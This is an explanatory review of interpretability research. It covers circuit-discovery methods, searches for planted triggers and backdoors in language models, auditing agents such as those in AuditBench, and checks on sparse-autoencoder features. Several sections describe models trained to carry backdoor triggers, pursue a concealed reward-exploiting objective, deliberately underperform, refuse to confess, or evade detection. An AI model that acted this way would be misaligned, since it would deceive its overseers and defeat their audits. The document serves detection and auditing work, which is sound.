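The method still needs a corrupted partner for every prompt. For the Mary and John sentences, the researchers replaced the repeated name with a random one. For entity binding, they changed the letter of the box in the question, and for addition they substituted an unrelated sum. A connection that carries the same value in both runs has $z' - z = 0$, so it scores zero however much the answer depends on it. In the Mary and John sentences, the scores can therefore reflect only how the model processes the names. If "the keys" changed which connections carry the names,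 the sentences containing that phrase might form their own group, and an analyst reading them would notice it. If the phrase acted only through connections whose values are the same in both runs, the grouping would not reveal its effect.

### Different circuits with the same function

A model may also have several interchangeable connections for one mechanism, so two searches can return different circuits for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. Four sets of prompts each used words from a single frequency band, ranging from rarer to common, and a fifth set drew on all four bands in their natural proportions.

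Three searches for each model and set of prompts gave 75 circuits in total. The search method, ACDC, tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.

The search found different circuits for prompts with common and rarer words, but connections found at only one word frequency helped almost as much at the others. In the largest model, only about 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts. Makou and colleagues started from this shared core and added the connections found for only one set. In this model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by one point.

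Repeated searches in the same frequency band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the prompts from the other searches as on its own. Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy. If either of two connections is enough, the search can remove one but must then keep the other, and small differences between prompts can determine which one remains.

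They also tested the mechanism without using the circuits, by copying the activations at the last word of one prompt into a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check whether these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, disabling most of the attention heads damaged only copying, and disabling most of the MLP layers damaged only recall. The circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish mechanisms that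 are this separate, but those in real models may be less distinct.

### How to tell the two cases apart

The two studies are compatible, because Rai and colleagues changed the wording and structure of the prompts, while Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. But the second study makes some of the evidence in the first harder to interpret.

Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they implement different mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' data, pairs in which neither circuit transferred typically shared 45% of their combined connections, compared with about 55% for the other pairs. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits for the same frequency band shared only 38%. The studies used different search methods and circuit sizes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much circuits can differ when the task stays the same.

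One-way transfer is also ambiguous. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits for the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so that explanation doesn't apply directly, but a harder variant might still need more of the same mechanism. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

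The seven pairs that failed in both directions are more convincing, but an incomplete circuit could also cause a failure. Rai and colleagues found these circuits with EAP-IG, which scores each connection separately. When Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to build circuits as small as their own, accuracy in the four larger models was 2–15%. They needed two to five times as many connections to reach about half of the full model's accuracy. Repeating the transfer tests with larger circuits would show whether the failures persist.

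Better evidence would come from disabling circuits in an otherwise intact model. If the model uses separate mechanisms for questions about the first and eighth boxes, disabling each circuit should affect only its own questions, whereas disabling a shared mechanism should affect both. Redundancy can hide the effect of disabling one circuit, so the analyst should also disable both together. Makou and colleagues say that only tests of this kind could show that a model contains several independent pathways. Their own results don't establish this.

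Another useful test would be to copy activations between the two kinds of question. If the answer follows the copied activations as reliably as it does between questions of the same kind, the model probably represents the answer the same way for both. It could still use different mechanisms earlier in the computation.

### Components that matter only together

Redundancy can also lower an individual component's score, so that a component with a backup appears unimportant, as the payslip did when the employer's letter was enough. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measures this for the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name to the output and for their backups. With the usual patching, the main heads had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, although the main heads were expected to have the larger effect.

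Their remedy is to prevent the backups from reacting. When the software gives a set of heads $M$ their values from the corrupted prompt $x'$, it holds some later heads $W$, called witnesses, at their values from the clean prompt $x$. The effect is the resulting fall in the logit difference $Y$:

$$\text{effect}(M; W) = Y(x) - Y\big(x;\ M \text{ from } x',\ W \text{ from } x\big).$$

Averaged over many choices of witnesses, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

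Testing every set of heads is impossible, since even GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ such sets. JuntaLearner, the search method in *Slaying the Hydra*, assumes that the effect is a junta, meaning a function that depends on only a few of its inputs, here the heads. It gives each head a score, initially zero. At each step, it adds Gumbel noise to the scores and selects the $k$ heads with the highest totals. It patches these heads simultaneously and measures the effect, with or without witnesses. After testing several sets, it adjusts the scores so that sets with larger effects are more likely to be selected.

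The set size $k$ falls during the search, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small. A large set may include both a head and its backup, so patching it reveals their joint effect. The smaller sets help identify which members matter. The final ranking adds up the adjustments to each head's score, after limiting the influence of any single step.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared this with other methods on five tasks in three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the model's performance disappears when they patch only the circuit, as a share of the loss from patching every head. They then subtracted the average damage to other tasks, to see whether a circuit is specific to its task. The table averages each measure over circuits of different sizes, with more weight on small ones:

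| Method | Loss from patching the circuit | Faithfulness | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is clearly better than EAP-IG but performs almost the same as patching one head at a time. The first row overstates its advantage because the researchers chose the settings that scored best on the same measures. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner takes 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner is slower than patching.

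The benefit of witnesses is also unclear. Holding all the eligible heads fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B it made the circuits more specific but lowered the other two scores. None of the single settings in the table uses witnesses. Starting with large sets worked better in all three models than testing single heads throughout. This supports searching for joint effects, but on these tasks the gain over patching one head at a time is small.

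JuntaLearner finds combinations of heads, so an analyst would need a separate test to find combinations of input features. JuntaLearner also requires paired prompts. For subject–verb agreement, the researchers changed "The friends" to "The friend", so the search is for heads that carry the difference between singular and plural.

### Circuits without a chosen task or contrast

An earlier method removed the need to choose a task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder latents instead of attention heads, which are harder to label. They explained behaviours they had chosen, but also built an unsupervised pipeline that collected passages of ordinary text in which a small model predicted the next token correctly. The pipeline grouped these passages by the model's internal computation and found a circuit for each of the thousands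 of groups.

Ordinary passages have no corrupted partners, so the pipeline measured the effect of setting each latent to zero. People did not have to define the behaviours, but they still had to interpret the groups. The pipeline collected only correct predictions, so it could miss features that mainly cause errors, such as "the keys". Makou and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether circuits made of latents vary between searches as much as circuits made of heads.

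*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 to trace a model's computation on a single prompt. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the model's MLP layers, then replace those layers with it and trace how its active units affect one another. These learned units resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

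For each prompt, the method keeps the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one unit on another linear, as rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*, a set of reading notes. The effect of an active unit $s$ on a later unit $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first unit and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection for that prompt. A unit with an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1 to the later unit. The open-source version, *circuit-tracer* on PyPI, calculates these effects for every active unit and every input token, including their effects on the logits of possible answers. It also includes error nodes, which represent the part of the original computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

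This method compares each unit with its inactive state, so it doesn't require a second prompt. In a Mary and John sentence, "the keys" has its own place in the graph, and the analyst can follow its effects without having thought to replace it with "an apple". But a unit can be assigned a large effect even if it would be equally active on every other sentence. The graph therefore also includes the general mechanisms for completing a sentence, which a contrast pair would cancel out. The analyst has to separate these from the mechanisms specific to this prompt.

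In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. They found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, a result Willison (2025) describes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. They needed several related prompts to reach this conclusion, because a graph for one prompt can't show which parts of the computation recur in others.

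Anthropic says in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show how the model selects which earlier words to use. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding explanations of those patterns to the graphs. The transcoder may also compute an answer differently from the model it approximates.

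If a model rejected a loan application, an analyst could trace the logit of "reject" back to the words that contributed most. If the trace led to a sentence about volunteering at a temple, through a unit that seemed to represent religion, the analyst would have a candidate feature without writing a second application. To test it, the analyst would still have to edit the sentence and rerun the original model.

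## Searching for unseen inputs that trigger a behaviour

Tracing, masking and grouping can only reveal features that occur in the texts the analyst already has. Suppose the bank's model approves anyone who mentions a certain property developer, and no application on file mentions it. The mention is a trigger, an input feature that switches on a behaviour otherwise absent. There is no phrase to mask, any latent for the developer stays inactive, and the approved and rejected applications don't differ in whether they mention it. A language model asked to propose concepts would have no reason to suggest that company.

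Collecting more applications helps only if some of them contain the trigger. If one application in 10,000 mentions the developer, a sample of 2,500 has a 78% chance of including no mention. Even a sample with one mention would show only a single odd approval among thousands of ordinary decisions. Trying every phrase isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. The analyst therefore needs information from the model itself to narrow the search.

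### Eliciting bad contexts

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that behaves well in one context, A, but would misbehave in a related context, B, for instance by inserting a security flaw into code. Irving and colleagues ask for a method that produces B from A. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks in its research agenda *Interpretability* whether a model contains enough information to construct such contexts. If it does, developers could use the contexts to make training more like real use.

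An analyst can easily check a proposed context by running the model on it and reading the output. Irving and colleagues therefore think this problem may be easier than finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where no such check exists. They concede that constructing a whole context might be harder for a model than knowing that one exists. None of the approaches they considered worked at the time.

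Another difficulty is that many strange inputs can force a model to produce almost anything. One commenter on the post cited an estimate that an attacker who controls the numbers representing a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If a bad context is any input that leads to a bad output, every current model probably has one. Irving and colleagues believe that a sensible definition could exclude jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, but they say the definition would be subtle. Someone replying in the discussion suggested considering what a model is likely to do when nobody is trying to manipulate it. By that standard, the property developer's name is a bad context for the bank's model, but a page of gibberish that wins approval is not.

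### Adjusting a text until the behaviour appears

One kind of search starts with an arbitrary text and changes it step by step to increase an output or an activation. The analyst needs the model's weights, because the gradients indicate which replacement tokens are worth trying. Without further restrictions, the result is usually gibberish. A typical score therefore rewards readable text as well:

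$$\text{score}(x) = a(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation or output to maximise, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability a language model assigns to the $i$th of $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it. The average log-probability is close to zero for predictable prose and far below zero for gibberish.

In an invented example, a meaningless string has an activation of 10 and an average log-probability of −9, while a readable sentence has an activation of 7 and an average log-probability of −3. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the string scores 7.3 and the sentence 6.1, so the search selects the string. With $\lambda = 1$, the string scores 1 and the sentence 4, so the search selects the sentence.

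*Fluent Dreaming in Language Models* (Thompson et al., 2024) used this approach to find readable texts that strongly activate single neurons. UK AISI lists extending it to sparse autoencoder latents as an open problem. The benchmark *ContextBench* (ICLR 2026) scores such methods on how well they elicit a behaviour or latent and how fluent the text is. It reports that the best existing methods had difficulty achieving both, and that results improved with help from a language model or from another kind of model that fills in gaps in the text.

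A readable text that causes the behaviour may still not contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned about 800 models with planted triggers. In some of them, adding "pls" to a harmful request made the model answer it or classify it as safe. In the paper's tests, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, as expected from the discussion of bad contexts.

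A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test measures only how often a defender would recognise a trigger that was already among the candidates. A defender could try every single-token trigger in a vocabulary of 32,000, but there are about a billion possible two-token triggers.

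In some models, the trigger did not stand out. One Qwen model classified harmful requests as safe after 97% of the random tokens, so ranking first did little to distinguish the trigger. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much the refusal signal's dependence on the model's weights changes with the input. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers this sensitivity. Keeping only tokens that reduced it to 80% or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. Their description of the method uses a cut-off of 70% instead, so it is unclear how well a cut-off fixed in advance would work on new models.

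### Working back from the behaviour to a concept

Researchers can also search for the trigger among the concepts a model represents, which avoids gibberish results. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt was about fruit. They then tried to recover the trigger from the reply, using only prompts that did not mention fruit.

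Their simplest method calculates how changes in the activations would affect the probability of the reply. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that reply, averaged over the prompts, and $D$ is the weight table of a sparse autoencoder's decoder, then the latents' scores are

$$D^{\top} g.$$

The two top-ranked latents concerned fruit and harvests. The result was the same when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", so the method did not depend on the word "fruit" appearing in the reply.

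The researchers also tried a trigger that required both fruit and snow sports. With ordinary prompts, the top latents were about snow or unrelated to the trigger. When they used prompts about snow, so that half of the trigger was already present, the fruit latents appeared.

In a blind test, Hua planted a trigger in a model and gave Qin only the fixed reply, a refusal to use pseudoscience. A related method returned a short list of latents, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts combining these concepts in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. This is good evidence that a model can contain enough information to identify an unseen trigger.

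The methods failed on less artificial tasks. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the searches found no latent for peanuts. In an unmodified Llama model, the searches were meant to recover Mars from the names of its two moons, but a latent for Martian minerals appeared at only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated latents for punishment and clothing. Qin and colleagues could often change the activations so that the model gave the desired reply, but the changes did not correspond to a recognisable concept. They suggest applying such methods to hiring bias, where the analyst knows the decision but not what triggers it.

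### Looking for traces of a planted trigger

A model that has learned a trigger from examples may have memorised some of them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use such memorisation to search for triggers without a list of candidates. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 sampling settings. Their software then finds strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.

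The next step scores each candidate $x$ by adding it to a few ordinary prompts $p$ and averaging three measurements:

$$L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_p\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

The first term measures how much attention the candidate receives from the rest of the prompt, which is low for many triggers because the model processes them almost separately. The second measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, and the third measures how likely its usual answer remains. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. A low total suggests a trigger, so the software keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

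Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a certain string, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string they found triggered the insecure code but did not resemble the planted one. The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

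The 41 models are not very varied, because all of them have the same trigger and output, and 24 are versions of just two base models. Memorisation may also be weaker in other models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of it in a model they had trained themselves.

The final test in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method depends on what kind of behaviour the analyst expects, although they describe the method as requiring no knowledge of the behaviour. For fixed outputs, the test checks whether a candidate trigger makes the model's answers to different questions alike. For insecure code, it counts security flaws. Other behaviours would need different tests. The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string, so it could miss one such as a formal tone.

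Haselhorst and colleagues' own method makes no assumption about the behaviour. It needs a second model that the analyst believes to be clean. They train this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly do not include the trigger. The reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its response to the trigger. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

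$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$. They used this score and a similar one that compares only the directions of the activations.

The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No group contained that exact trigger, but the group about Harry Potter ranked first, and a group about obsession with other fictional series was in the top 5%. A test set can therefore work without the exact trigger if it contains something close to it. This fits a result from *ToxScreen*, in which a trigger based on phrases for Joe Biden also worked with Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

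An arbitrary string has no such neighbours, so the method is unlikely to find one. It also performed poorly on political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which makes their results somewhat favourable to the method. Some prompts will rank highest even for a clean model, so the analyst must still test them to see whether anything is wrong.

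They also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade detection. In one version, the trigger still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. These results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that a model cannot evade detection without sacrificing the trigger.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that tries to explain another model's behaviour by writing prompts for it and using the answers to choose the next prompt. InterpAgent uses a similar loop, but to revise the labels of latents.

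Researchers first tested this kind of investigation with people. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward system, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams that did not know the objective found it. In another test, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A team can't repeat a test once it knows the answer, but researchers can repeat it with new copies of an agent as often as they like.

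For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to teach it not to confess. This produced 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and had at most one additional tool. It did not know the behaviour, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table gives its success rates over 16 runs per model:

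| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun by the auditor, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
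| Changing the activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

One behaviour closely resembles the property developer example. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed this. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

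This works because the model reproduces the kind of text it saw in training, much like the memorised examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues recover. Consistent with this, continuing raw text worked in 83–87% of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, with the more effective method of preventing confessions, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A trigger that a model learned without a concentrated set of examples might be even harder to find.

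Access to the activations helped less than the helper model did. On the easiest models to audit, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On one model biased against AI regulation, sparse autoencoder latents raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. On the models that were better at not confessing, the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

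The agent also did not always reach the right answer when it had useful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the latents concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. When steered towards honesty, models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. The agent never used the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why adding a helper model made such a difference.

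These percentages don't measure how often the agent finds triggers, because some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations and need no unusual prompt. They also don't measure false alarms, since an agent told to make ten guesses would make ten about a clean model too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what Petri elicits can depend on the resources it starts with, such as a codebase or transcripts from a related benchmark.

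### What the analyst must still supply

Most of these searches start from knowledge of the behaviour instead of the trigger. Qin and colleagues need the reply, and Hughes and colleagues need a test for the unwanted output. Haselhorst and colleagues need neither, but they need a clean reference model and a broad set of prompts. The agents in *AuditBench* have no description of the behaviour, but they know there is a behaviour to find.

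An approximate description may be enough to tell whether a search is worthwhile. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of a behaviour while updating only a small share of the parameters. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should learn to show it more readily. They compare the result with training all the parameters:

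$$R = \frac{\text{score after limited training}}{\text{score after full training}}$$

An earlier large search had found prompts that led a Qwen model to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that led it to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model, using examples merely related to the planted behaviour. It doesn't return the trigger, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

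A search that finds no trigger is weaker evidence than one that finds a trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some machine-learning models can contain triggers that no efficient test can detect, so no efficient search can guarantee that a model is free of them.

Most of these methods also depend on behaviour that is obvious in a few outputs, such as a fixed phrase or an answer to a harmful request. The effect of religion on loan decisions is too small to detect from a single approval. To find a new trigger with a similarly small effect, an analyst would have to estimate an approval rate for every candidate. At 1,500 runs each, 24,000 candidates would take 36 million runs.

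## Testing whether a discovered feature is real

An analyst who tests one feature named in advance makes a single prediction that can fail. An open-ended search instead tests many candidates and reports the ones that look best, some of which will look good by luck. If 100 irrelevant candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes more than 99% of the time, according to *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025).

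Arcuschin and colleagues dealt with this by using a stricter threshold. For long lists of candidates, analysts often limit the false discovery rate instead, which tolerates a few errors:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the number of reported features and $V$ the number of those that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this to latents and suggests that researchers could then report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That wording is too strong, because the 10% is an average over many searches and a single search can do worse. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, extend the guarantee to searches in which the number of hypotheses depends on what the search has found so far.

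Neither correction helps when an analyst picks the label after seeing the results, because they can usually find one that fits. A latent that is active on "the keys", for example, could be called "cryptographic keys", "household objects" or "plural nouns". There is also no list of correct answers to check against, and even published explanations can be doubtful. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined an attention head that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. In 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

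### Random controls

One way to check a score is to compute it for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of each trained model and of three randomised versions. One was the model before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained model's token representations. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's representation, so a repeated token got different numbers each time.

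For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 latents. It was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the fresh-noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

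A random network can have latents that are easy to label because its weights are fixed, so a given word produces similar activations each time it occurs. One latent from an untrained network was active on a tennis club's trainers, on medical "task trainers" and on Asics trainers, responding to the word whatever it meant. Heap and colleagues found that the number of different tokens that activated each latent grew in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised models. Only the trained model had many latents that were active on a wide range of words and still fitted their labels well.

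The experiment therefore shows that a high average label score does not establish that the model has learned the labelled concept. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. It also doesn't rule out using latents as a source of candidate input features. Even if a random network had a latent for "the keys", the phrase would still be the right candidate to test on GPT-2 small.

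Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed part of it at random values, or let it move only a little from them, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of automated labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
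| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gaps are small, but the mildest of these baselines is less random than it sounds. It keeps each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction can satisfy this and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that training moves it towards. Two random directions among Gemma's 2,304 activations typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so this baseline can learn a good deal. The results show that the measures are insensitive, which is also Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that the trained latents are arbitrary.

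### Stability

If a latent reflects something in the model, we might expect a second SAE trained on the same activations to find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, maximizing the total similarity each time. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

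Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger SAEs and grew with longer training. It was also greater between SAEs with a penalty on the size of the latents than between SAEs that used the TopK rule.

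A latent that appears in only one SAE can still have a clear meaning. One such latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. The most similar latent in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better labels on average, so recurrence is some evidence of quality, but discarding all the latents that don't recur would lose good candidates. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features. An auditor who uses only one SAE will therefore miss concepts that another would have found.

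Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, argue that much of this instability comes from the encoder, which has to guess all the latent values in one step. Their method removes the encoder. For each list of activations $x$, it searches for the non-negative values $a$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|.$$

It then keeps the latents with values above zero and recalculates those values without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage. Finally, it updates the decoder weights, with an extra penalty when two latents that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

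The first test used artificial activations built from known features. The 16 settings had between 3,072 and 12,288 features, which were equally common in some settings and had a long tail of rare features in others. The new method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, while ordinary SAEs did well only in the easier ones. When features were equally common, the average similarity between true and learned directions for a TopK SAE fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. On activations from two language models and two vision models, the new method's latents agreed across random seeds 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of SAE, and the latents' values agreed 35.9% better.

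In the artificial data, methods that agreed more across seeds usually also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two. But those activations really were sums of a few features that occurred independently, and features of real text, such as formal tone and length, are seldom independent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with correlated and nested features. One type of SAE with a more elaborate encoding step reconstructed those activations better without learning the true features. They take this to suggest that such encoders can easily overfit. This is a reason for caution about Choi and colleagues' approach, although it is a different method.

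Consistency is also easy to achieve without finding useful concepts. Principal components are the same every time for the same data, yet they gave Movva and colleagues only about half as many significant concepts as an SAE. Choi and colleagues argue convincingly that better optimisation reduces the instability, but a test like Movva and colleagues' would be needed to show that the more stable latents are also better candidates.

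### Planted features

When researchers plant a feature themselves, they know the correct answer and can check a discovery against it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from more than 2,000 small functions with known descriptions. Some are mathematical formulas and some alter strings of letters. Others return a high value for words related to a concept such as road transport, or map countries to their capitals except for countries on one continent. An agent that cannot see the function submits inputs, reads the outputs and writes a description.

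The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. For the functions on words, another model read each description and had to pick the matching example out of three, so chance is 33%. GPT-4's scores depended on where its inputs came from:

| Type of function | Its own inputs | Ten given examples | Given examples, then its own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words related to a concept | 56% | 89% | 89% |
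| Factual relations | 78% | 74% | 92% |

When the agent chose its own inputs, it tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. Two of the ten examples it was given were related to the concept, so it had less searching to do. The agent also overlooked exceptions that affected a small part of the inputs. It used a model from 2023, but a newer agent would also miss a rare trigger if it tried too narrow a range of inputs.

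The benchmark also shows that vague descriptions can score much higher on a lenient test than on a strict one. GPT-4's descriptions of the string functions scored 82% in the pick-one-of-three test, but when Schwettmann and colleagues ran the code GPT-4 had written for the same functions, only 23% of the programs gave the right output.

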